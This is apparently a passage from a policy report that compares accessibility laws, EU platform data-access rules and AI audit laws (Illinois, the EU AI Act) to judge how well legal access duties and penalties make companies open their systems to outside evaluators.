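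The number of suits also depends on where plaintiffs can win, so a drop in filings does not necessarily mean that websites have improved. California's federal courts received only four website suits in 2025, because courts there have held that the ADA does not cover online-only businesses. In New York, federal filings fell from 2,560 in 2022 to 1,021 in 2025. Launey and Vu explain that federal judges there had begun to demand more evidence that plaintiffs were personally affected, so many plaintiffs went to state courts.

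### Whether suits lead to repairs

A plaintiff who wins in federal court can get legal fees and an order to fix the website, but generally no damages, as Level Access' *Web Accessibility Lawsuits* explains. UsableNet's *The State of ADA App and Web Accessibility Lawsuits in 2024* says that the vast majority of cases settle quickly and that lawyers' fees make up most of the cost.

This has led to a dispute about whom the suits benefit. Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026) reports that one plaintiffs' firm has filed more than 3,000 similar suits in federal court. A disability-rights lawyer writing for LFLegal distinguishes civil rights suits from quick suits that mainly enrich a lawyer, and warns that the quick suits put the ADA at risk.

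UsableNet's figures give some support to the critics. In 2025, 1,427 suits, or 45% of the federal total, were against companies that had already faced one. Thorough repairs after the earlier suits should have left less to sue over. However, some of these companies may own several websites, and a repaired site can break again after a redesign. UsableNet's monthly figures also add up to more than 1,400 suits against companies that used overlays. Some companies may have bought an overlay as a cheap response to an earlier suit.

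The most direct evidence comes from researchers who compared archived copies of five sued organisations' websites with those of similar organisations that nobody had sued. They found some evidence that suits had improved accessibility at Southwest Airlines, Priceline and Atlanta's transit authority, but weaker evidence for AOL and the jewellery chain Claire's. Southwest had won its case in 2002, so any effect on its website must have come from the cost or publicity of the suit.

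Five cases are too few to show whether the thousands of suits filed each year lead to repairs. The Target case shows that a suit can produce repairs when the settlement sets out the work and allows someone to check it. The terms of most other settlements are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the businesses repaired their websites.

### The communications law of 2010

The Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act requires companies that make equipment or sell services for email, text messaging, internet calls or video calls to make them accessible if they can do so with reasonable effort and expense. They can build in the accessibility features or rely on another company's software, such as a screen reader, if customers can get it at little or no cost. Mobile phone makers must also make built-in web browsers accessible to blind people. Unlike Section 508, the law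 doesn't list accessibility API fields.

Customers can't sue under this law, so they have to go through the FCC:

1. The customer asks the FCC's Disability Rights Office for help, and the office spends at least 30 days trying to settle the dispute with the company.
2. If that fails, the customer can file an informal complaint, which costs nothing.
3. The company has to answer, and may have to show from its records what it did to make the product accessible.
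4. The FCC investigates and has to decide within 180 days.

The FCC can order a company to fix a service, but for a device it can only require changes to the next generation. A customer who wins a complaint about a phone may therefore have to wait for a new model. The original law allowed fines of up to $100,000 a day, with a limit of $1 million for a continuing violation.

Companies must also keep records of their accessibility work, including how they consulted disabled people, and an officer must certify every year that the records exist. The FCC can inspect these records when it receives a complaint. Section 508 complainants can count on much less documentation, since half of federal agencies do not systematically track the results of their software tests.

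The FCC has also excused whole classes of products. Video game makers had a waiver for the chat features in their games until the end of 2018, and basic e-readers received an indefinite one in 2016. The law's effect on the products it does cover is difficult to judge. Apple had already put the VoiceOver screen reader on the iPhone in 2009, a year before Congress passed the law.

### The European Accessibility Act

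The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers products such as computers, phones and their operating systems, and consumer services such as online shops, banking and e-books. It therefore applies to both platform makers and online sellers. Service companies with fewer than ten employees are exempt if their turnover or balance sheet is at most €2 million, and other companies can claim an exemption if compliance would impose a disproportionate burden.

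The Act states its requirements in general terms, and EN 301 549 provides the technical detail. The U.S. Access Board's *Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Standards and Guidelines*, a proposed revision of its rules, cited the 2014 edition of this standard, which Europe had written for public purchasing. The Board argued that similar rules in the U.S. and Europe would create a larger market for accessible products.

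The two sets of rules have very similar requirements for accessibility APIs. EN 301 549 also requires platforms to document their accessibility services and to let other programs read the same basic facts about each element. It is more explicit about applications, which must use the platform's documented services if they have a user interface. An application therefore can't meet the standard just by running on a platform with a good API.

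Each country chooses its own penalties. Germany's maximum fine is €100,000, and in Ireland a serious violation can carry a prison sentence of up to 18 months. Disability organisations can also bring cases, so enforcement does not depend on individual customers.

Some of the first public actions came from such organisations. In July 2025, apiDV and Droit Pluriel sent formal notices to the French grocery chains Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard, demanding that they make their online shops accessible by September. In November they took the chains to court. These cases show that organisations are willing to use the law, but it is too early to tell whether fines or court orders change what companies do.

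### The survey of one million home pages

The best long-term measurements come from WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University. Every year since 2019, it has scanned the home pages of the top million websites with WAVE, its automated checker. WAVE examines each page after the browser has run the page's code, so it can check elements that the code adds while the page loads. WebAIM (2025) counts a barrier as an error only if it noticeably affects users and very likely violates WCAG.

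The table compares the survey's failure rates, which Ott compiled in *This Still Not for Everyone*, with Launey and Vu's count of federal suits.

| Year | Home pages with at least one detected failure | Federal website suits |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | 2,256 |
| 2020 | 98.1% | 2,523 |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 2,895 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 3,255 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | 2,794 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 2,452 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 3,117 |
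| 2026 | 95.9% | Year not complete |

The failure rate fell slowly from 2020 to 2025, whether suits were increasing or declining. It then rose in February 2026, after a year with more suits and eight months after the European Accessibility Act began to apply. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average number of errors per page also rose, from 51 to 56.1.

The increase in errors doesn't show that the laws failed, since it might have been larger without them. The survey covers websites worldwide, many of which aren't subject to American or European law. The average page also grew from 1,257 elements to 1,437 in a year, which gave developers more opportunities to make mistakes. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) reports that WebAIM suspects third-party code and AI-assisted programming contributed to the increase.

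The failure rate is also a crude measure. A page that goes from 50 errors to one still counts as a failure, and a page can pass and still be unusable because an automated checker can't detect every barrier. WebAIM also scans only home pages, so it usually misses a shop's checkout, where a blind customer would look for the "Pay" button.

### Why pages with more accessibility markup had more errors

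WebAIM has repeatedly found more errors on pages that use ARIA labels, which describe page elements to assistive technology, than on pages that don't. In 2025, pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 for pages without it. In 2026 the averages were 59.1 and 42.

WebAIM found in 2025 that 35% of ARIA menus created barriers because they lacked necessary markup or did not respond properly to the user. When a screen reader announces a menu, users expect certain keys to work, so a false announcement can be worse than none.

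But most of the difference could be due to page complexity. WebAIM points out that pages with ARIA are more complex. Suppose 4% of the elements on every page have an error, which is close to the actual average in 2025. A simple page with 700 elements would have 28 errors, and a complex page with 1,400 would have 56. If only the complex pages used ARIA, pages with ARIA would have twice as many errors, even if ARIA had caused none of them.

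Developers also tend to need ARIA when they build their own controls, which are harder to get right than standard ones. ARIA markup can make an existing problem easier to find, because an automated checker can detect that an ARIA menu lacks some of its parts but may not identify an unmarked group of clickable shapes as a menu.

The difference in errors between pages with and without ARIA has varied a lot. Pages with ARIA had 41% more errors than other pages in 2021 (WebAIM, 2021) and 70% more in 2022. By 2025 they had more than twice as many, but in 2026 the difference was back to 41%, although the average page had 27% more ARIA than the year before. If ARIA were the main cause of the extra errors, the difference should have increased. A better test would compare pages of similar size built with the same software, or scan the same pages before and after developers added ARIA.

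### Buyers, application developers and platforms

Federal agencies usually require accessibility in their contracts but often fail to check whether the product meets the requirement. This may be partly because an agency that rejects inaccessible software has to manage without it. Still, .gov home pages averaged 19.6 accessibility errors in WebAIM's 2025 survey, compared with 51 for all home pages surveyed. Section 508 may explain some of the difference, but it does not cover state and local governments, which run many .gov sites. Government pages also rarely carry advertising, which WebAIM found on many of the pages with the most errors.

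**Application developers.** Under the ADA, the duty falls on the business that runs the website, and UsableNet notes that web development agencies are not legally responsible under current law. Online shops received 70% of the suits in 2025, and shopping sites had the most errors of any category in WebAIM's survey that year, with an average of 71.2. Suits may not work, lawyers may sue shops because it is easy to find fault with them, or pages full of products may be hard to build well.

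Platforms have complied best. Windows, Apple's systems and Android all have documented accessibility APIs, and there are so few platforms that omissions are easy to notice. The law only partly explains this. Microsoft released its first accessibility API in May 1997, more than a year before Congress gave Section 508 its present form. Massachusetts and Missouri had earlier threatened not to buy Windows 95, which probably mattered more. Microsoft also tightened its Windows logo rules in 1997, so even in that period it is hard to separate the effects of public purchasing, private rules and better technology.

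A government could require an audit interface when it buys AI systems, but judging by the Section 508 figures, this would probably achieve little unless someone tested the interface on delivery. Complaints would probably reveal even less than they do in accessibility, because an official who uses a chatbot can't tell that its tool-call logs are incomplete.

Researchers could use the European Accessibility Act to measure the effect of a legal duty more reliably. Online shops just small enough to be exempt use much the same software as those just above the size limit, and AI-assisted programming has affected both. Researchers could scan archived copies of both groups' checkouts from before and after June 2025. If the shops covered by the law improved more than the exempt ones, the law would be the most likely reason.

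## How legal access to platform data for researchers has worked

Since 2023, the EU has required the largest online platforms to share data with researchers. This law is newer than the accessibility laws, but it is a closer precedent for AI audits because a social media company has more to lose from openness than a shop with an unlabelled "Pay" button. If researchers ask whether the company's recommendations spread foreign propaganda before an election, the evidence is in its own data and could lead to a fine. AI developers face the same conflict of interest when evaluators ask for access.

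### Voluntary access and how it ended

Twitter and Meta once gave researchers data without any legal duty to do so. Twitter had a free research API that let academics search its archive of public posts. Meta owned CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, and let many researchers and journalists use it for free.

Twitter, now X, announced the end of free API access in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and offered researchers the Meta Content Library, which they must apply to use. Researchers had no right to the old tools, so they could do little but protest. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI began offering evaluators in autumn 2026 is also voluntary, and either company could withdraw it.

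### What Article 40 requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from these services.

Article 40(12) covers public data, meaning data that people can see in the platform's own interface:

1. The researcher applies to the platform. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public security.
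2. The platform decides whether the researcher qualifies.
3. If so, the platform must provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, and the platform doesn't make the decision:

1. The researcher, who must belong to a research organisation, applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator.
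2. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European headquarters, often Ireland, vets the researcher and sends the platform a request.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can give only two reasons: that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.
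4. The platform must also propose another way to meet the researcher's needs. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for accessing non-public data. It created a central website for applications and requires platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know what they can request. Researchers have been able to use this procedure only since October 2025, so most of the evidence so far concerns public data.

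The second procedure is the better model for an AI law because a platform that claims a trade secret has to suggest an alternative, and a regulator judges the claim. Under the first, the company decides who may study it, and the enforcement record shows that this can work badly.

### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for failures in researchers' access to public data (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The other two breaches were a paid "blue checkmark" that misled users and an inadequate database of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US*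 (2025) called the amount lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Musk's other businesses.

Republicans on a US congressional committee published a partly redacted copy of the decision in January 2026, and Marsh and Seiling worked from that copy. Neither is a neutral observer. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried and failed to get data from X, and Seiling coordinates a project that collects researchers' experiences of applying for data access.

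In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches. X promised free access, faster screening and new terms of service, and has six months to carry out the plan. An outside auditor will then check the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had called the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the audit. Even if X meets the January 2027 deadline, researchers will have waited more than three years since the duty took effect.

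X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission said it would defend the fine. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, worries that X adopted the plan only to avoid daily penalties, and that a successful appeal could weaken the rules for every platform.

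### Delay

For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none, according to Marsh and Seiling. Later, three employees worked on applications part-time. X would ask for more details on one point and then reject the application over a different one. It sometimes took more than a month to reply, but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions.

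In May 2024, X accepted 4.7% of applications. Most of the other figures are redacted in the published decision, so it is unclear whether that month was typical. Samuel reports that X gave none of the applicants in Seiling's tracker direct access, though researchers may be more likely to report a rejection than a success. Some researchers have published their experiences to help later applicants. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) did so in *If at first you don't succeed* after their Article 40 request failed.

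On 4 February 2025, Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, and the Society for Civil Rights, a German legal group, sued X for data on the upcoming German election. A Berlin court ordered X to provide the data less than 72 hours later, according to Euronews (2025). The court lifted the order after a hearing in May because the case had not been urgent enough, according to Heise's *Data access for researchers*. However, the court still held that DRI could rely on the DSA to demand data.

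*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the case from the claimants' side. German courts expect people who seek an urgent order to act within about one or two months. Delay therefore also helps a platform in court, because a researcher who spends that time answering its questions may lose the chance of a quick ruling.

For its next project, on the 2026 Hungarian election, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A lower court dismissed the case because it thought DRI should not have brought it in Germany. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court reversed this and ordered X to give DRI free access to public data until 30 June, with no limit on quantity. The higher court treated X's refusal as a civil wrong, which let DRI sue in Germany instead of in Ireland, where litigation is expensive.

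The ruling is important because it recognises access as a right that researchers can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. But it doesn't bind other German courts, and researchers without a deadline would struggle to get an urgent order. Someone studying how a platform affects teenagers over five years, for example, would have to show that the case couldn't wait for ordinary proceedings. An AI law could avoid this problem by giving developers a fixed time to answer and treating silence as a refusal, so that evaluators know when they can go to court.

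### Narrow eligibility

Suppose an American researcher applies to X to collect posts about elections in several countries, some of them in the EU, to study foreign disinformation. Marsh and Seiling explain that X would have rejected the application, objecting that the researcher was not in the EU, that the study looked at how people misused X instead of how X worked, and that it was not "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU.

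The Commission rejected all three arguments. Article 40(12) requires the research to contribute to understanding risks in the EU, but researchers can live outside the EU, don't have to work for a university, and can compare EU elections with others.

In the Hungarian case, the court dismissed X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. These broad interpretations should help other applicants, unless the General Court overturns the Commission's interpretation. An AI developer could make similar objections to an evaluator who has criticised it in public, so an AI law should define who qualifies and let someone other than the developer apply that definition.

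### Contract terms

X's terms forbade researchers to scrape public data (copy it automatically from the website). X also steered people it had rejected towards paid access. The Commission found that X offered researchers data equivalent to its "Pro" service, which anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, argue that selling data undermines X's claims that it is confidential, because data any customer can buy can hardly be too sensitive for vetted researchers. Similarly, an AI developer that sells token probabilities to its customers can't reasonably withhold them from an evaluator as a trade secret.

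The Commission decided that a ban on scraping contradicts Article 40(12) and that eligible researchers don't need permission in advance. X has agreed to change its terms. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has promised only that its terms won't forbid scraping, so it might still block scrapers by technical means. A researcher would then have to prove eligibility to get unblocked.

Other terms affect what researchers can do with the data they get. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that some platforms want to see drafts before publication. Meta and TikTok also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that have become unavailable. This protects users who have changed their minds about a post, but it can prevent other researchers from checking the results.

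### Incomplete data

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. It cited burdensome procedures and tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. In November 2026, it made Meta's promises on two other parts of the same investigation legally binding. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes these promises, which cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, but it does not mention researchers' access.

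Bekavac and Mayer measured the gaps in the data. They ran one automated account on Instagram during the 2024 US election campaign and another on TikTok during the 2025 German campaign. The accounts mostly interacted with political content. Over more than 200 hours, the researchers recorded everything the platforms sent to the accounts' browsers, including more than 4,000 posts. They then searched for the same posts through the platforms' research APIs.

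| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts shown to the account that researchers could also get | About 75% | About 50% |
| Fields (items of information about a post) sent to a browser | 186 | 236 |
| Fields available through the research API | 32 | 100 |

The Instagram result reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed. Full access once covered only accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49.35% of the posts in the sample. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The newest minimum would exclude only 2.47% of the same posts. Meta made the second change 17 days after the Commission's preliminary finding, so regulatory pressure may have contributed.

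On TikTok, much of the loss probably came from posts that had disappeared from the platform. By 4 March 2025, 23.3% of the posts in the sample were no longer online. Only 54% of political posts were still available, compared with 79% of other posts. The researchers could not tell whether TikTok had removed the missing posts or users had deleted or hidden them. Either way, someone who studies an election through the API a few weeks later will miss many of the posts that voters saw, including some with more than a million plays.

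Neither API offers livestreams or Instagram's short-lived Stories, because new material takes too long to appear. Meta also allows only 1,000 queries a week. Bekavac and Palmieri write that downloading the comments on a handful of viral posts could use up the whole allowance.

The field counts are a less reliable measure of what researchers lose. The TikTok figures come from an earlier comparison in 2023, the Instagram figures come from a single post, and many of the fields may be useless for research. But the names of some missing fields suggest that they record content warnings, fact-checks or decisions to show a post to fewer people. Without them, researchers can see what users posted but not what the platform did about it. An AI audit would have the same gap if auditors received all of a model's answers but no record of which filters had acted.

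The APIs don't indicate why a post is missing. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) had to investigate this in *TikTok's Research API*, using scraping and data donated by users. The content they could not retrieve included advertisements and posts from accounts that TikTok had excluded. This is another reason to build an audit interface that shows why a field is empty.

This form of resistance has had the weakest remedy so far. X has promised "appropriate volumes" of data, but the published summary of its plan does not define the phrase. The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible" data either, so platforms have largely set the limits themselves. A list of required fields, like the audit interface specification above, would leave them less room to do so.

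Bekavac and Palmieri want X's auditor to compare the data researchers receive with what users see, as Bekavac and Mayer did. They warn that an auditor might check only that X has an application form and a free service. Audits under another part of the DSA have mostly checked procedures, and X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round. An AI law should therefore not let developers replace an auditor because they dislike the result.

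### Records and models

A law that grants access only to existing data can cover posts on X, but it would miss much of what evaluators of AI models need, because a model's answer to a new question doesn't exist until someone runs the model. Such a law could give evaluators logs and internal test results, but not the right to ask the model new questions or alter its activations.

This problem may arise under the DSA. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of conference notes, reports that ChatGPT has recently become subject to the Act's rules for very large services, as a search engine. Most conversations with ChatGPT are private, so the rule on public data may give researchers little. The procedure for vetted researchers could be more useful if it let them study samples of those conversations while protecting users' privacy. But neither rule was written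 for experiments on a model, which the EU's separate AI Act is better suited to cover.

Running a model also has an advantage over studying records. Researchers may never recover a post that a platform has deleted, but an evaluator who distrusts a developer's test results can repeat the tests or run different ones, as long as the developer keeps that version of the model available.

However, checking the developer's data is harder. Bekavac and Mayer could compare the research APIs with what an ordinary user's browser received, but no customer's browser receives a model's activations or internal logs. A regulator would need the power to inspect the developer's systems to check those.

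## What AI audit laws require and what refusing access costs

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission decides when to inspect an AI model, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. Illinois has become the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Each large developer there will have to hire an auditor every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

### The Illinois Act

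Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in early July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits it requires don't start until January 2028. The audits apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack by its model that seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

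The yearly audit works like this:

1. The developer chooses and pays an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act.
3. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to work on its premises, and impose confidentiality.
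4. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls.
5. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

The audit assesses the company's compliance, not its models. If a developer's framework requires a cyberattack test before each release, the auditor has to check that the developer ran the test and followed the framework in responding to the result. A developer whose test was too easy could still pass the audit, because the Act doesn't set a maximum level of risk or specify how hard a test should be.

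The Act doesn't prescribe a technical interface either. It never mentions APIs, activations or a right to query the model, and "materials" most naturally means documents. An auditor could argue that running the model is reasonably necessary to check what the developer has written about it, but the developer could disagree. The closest the Act comes to a technical specification is requiring developers to publish their risk summaries in an unspecified machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims".

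The Act's definition of "deploy" should help evaluators because it excludes sharing a model mainly for evaluation. A developer can therefore let outsiders test an unreleased model without first publishing the report that a release requires.

If the auditor and the developer disagree about what is reasonably necessary, the Act doesn't name anyone to decide. The auditor has to describe the kind of information it reviewed, but not what the developer refused to provide. The developer can redact the report before publication, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. Even the Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted copy. A court could presumably order the developer to produce the full version, but the Attorney General would first need grounds to sue.

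Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act, which rules out private suits. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The listed violations include failing to have an auditor perform the audit "as required", but not withholding material from the auditor. To penalize withholding, the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the necessary material is not the audit the law requires. That reading seems reasonable, but a developer could dispute it in court for a long time.

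The Attorney General might also learn of a refusal from an employee, since the Act protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation. The Act also forbids developers from making materially misleading statements about compliance, so a developer that withheld test results and then announced that it had passed a full audit could face a penalty for the announcement.

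### Other American laws and bills

California and New York have similar transparency laws but do not require an audit. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that developers in both states must describe how they use outside evaluators, which leaves them to decide how much outside evaluation to have. The table also includes a federal bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026).

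| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed; in force from January 2027 | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; in force from January 2027 | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
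| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (US Congress) | Introduced | Would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce | $250,000 per violation per day |

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits.

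Supporters of California's law call its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. An audit requirement like Illinois's would be one way to do this, but only if auditors could see enough to check the companies' claims.

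A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Developers may comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, if the state has approved it for this purpose and it requires outside audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. The voluntary government review of new models that President Trump ordered in June would not be enough.

### The Commission's power to demand access

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the developer has supplied is insufficient. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools,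 including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies the technical means that Article 92 leaves undefined. Access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. An evaluator could therefore read and alter activations, as the specification above would allow. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's employees can access. It can also set minimum speeds, so a developer can't comply by providing a connection too slow to use.

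The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, but only to the extent necessary for the evaluation. This prevents the developer from using the logs to prepare for the evaluators' questions.

The main weakness is that developers don't have to prepare this access in advance. The Commission writes a new specification for each evaluation and sets a deadline. A developer that has never given outsiders access to activations might need several weeks to build a connection, and one that wanted to delay could falsely claim the same. The regulation allows extensions for good reasons. With a standing interface, the Commission would rarely need to judge whether such a reason was genuine.

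Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Failure to give access is a separate offence, so the Commission would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that the developer had broken another rule, but it would have to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The fine must reflect how serious the offence was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

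The Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments to the Act, left both articles unchanged in the consolidated texts of 27 July 2026. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, and the detailed regulation followed on 10 August.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them and that most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. The requests may lead to a formal investigation.

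On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to the German news report *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

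The Commission appears not to have announced any demand for access under Article 92, or any fine under Article 101, so nobody knows how a developer would respond. It may have too few people to do many evaluations. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. If each evaluation took as much work as Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, which occupies six people for four months, 36 people doing nothing else could complete 18 a year.

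The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. The workshop will cover how much access these evaluators should have, how to settle disputes about the scope of their work, and whether they may publish what access a company refused them. The Illinois Act doesn't settle these questions either, so the Commission's answers could be useful in both the EU and Illinois.

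### One refusal under both laws

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue runs tests that suggest its new model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Its Illinois auditor asks for the full results to check whether the company followed its framework. The Commission asks for the same results and for access to the model so that its experts can repeat the tests. The developer refuses both the auditor's and the Commission's requests.

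If a developer in Illinois refused to share results with its auditor, the auditor could write the report without them, say in the report that something was missing, or resign. If the auditor resigned, the developer could hire another. To penalize the developer, the Attorney General would have to find out about the refusal, sue, and persuade a court that the audit fell short of the law. The penalty for a first violation could be up to $1 million.

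In the EU, the developer would be refusing the Commission itself, which can fine it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer could challenge the fine in court. In an urgent case, the Commission could order the developer to keep the model off the EU market without first opening these proceedings.

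| | Illinois, first violation | Illinois, later violation | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $3 million | $1.5 billion |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.002% | 0.006% | 3% |
| Time the developer takes to earn it in revenue | 11 minutes | 32 minutes | 11 days |

The maximum EU fine is 500 times the larger Illinois penalty. If the developer refused access in ten consecutive Illinois audits and paid the maximum each time, it would owe $28 million, less than 2% of one maximum EU fine. This assumes each refused audit counts as one violation. The Act doesn't say whether the Attorney General could instead count each withheld document as a separate violation.

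Illinois sets a daily penalty for one offence. A large developer that operates a frontier model in the state must file a disclosure statement with its address, main owners and contacts, and can owe $1,000 for each day it fails to do so. At that rate, the penalty would take more than eight years to reach $3 million.

### When refusing pays

A developer that cares only about money will refuse if giving access would cost it more than refusing. In symbols, refusal pays when

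*C* > *p* × *F* + *L*

where *C* is the cost of giving access, *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *L* is everything else the developer expects to lose by refusing, such as customers or contracts. The cost of giving access includes staff time, the risk of leaks, and the consequences of anything the evaluator discovers.

Suppose the cyberattack results would force the developer to delay its new model by a month and lose $200 million in profit. Suppose also that refusing has no consequences besides the penalty, so *L* is zero. In Illinois, the developer would save at least $197 million by refusing, even if it was certain to pay the $3 million penalty. More active enforcement by the Attorney General therefore could not make complying the more profitable choice.

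In the EU, whether a developer gains by refusing access depends on the chance and size of a fine. If the developer expects the maximum of $1.5 billion, refusing pays only if the chance of a fine is below about 13%, because refusing is worth $200 million (200/1,500). If it expects a tenth of the maximum, refusing pays even if a fine is certain, because $150 million is less than $200 million. The second case is plausible, since the Commission's fine on X under the Digital Services Act was lower than expected.

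Under the Schatz-Warner bill's daily penalties, a year of refusing access would cost the developer up to $91 million if the refusal counted as one violation. That is 30 times the larger Illinois penalty but still less than the $200 million the developer would save, an amount the penalty would match only after 800 days. A daily penalty based on revenue would work better for a company this size. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them, so it's unclear whether the Commission could charge a developer for each day of refusal.

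The formula probably exaggerates how often developers would refuse. Most large companies obey most laws without calculating whether compliance saves them money, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given evaluators access without being legally required to. A developer with good security and nothing to hide might spend only a few million dollars on an audit and could easily justify that to avoid a lawsuit. The Illinois penalty therefore works best on developers that would probably cooperate anyway, and is least likely to persuade one that has found something alarming.

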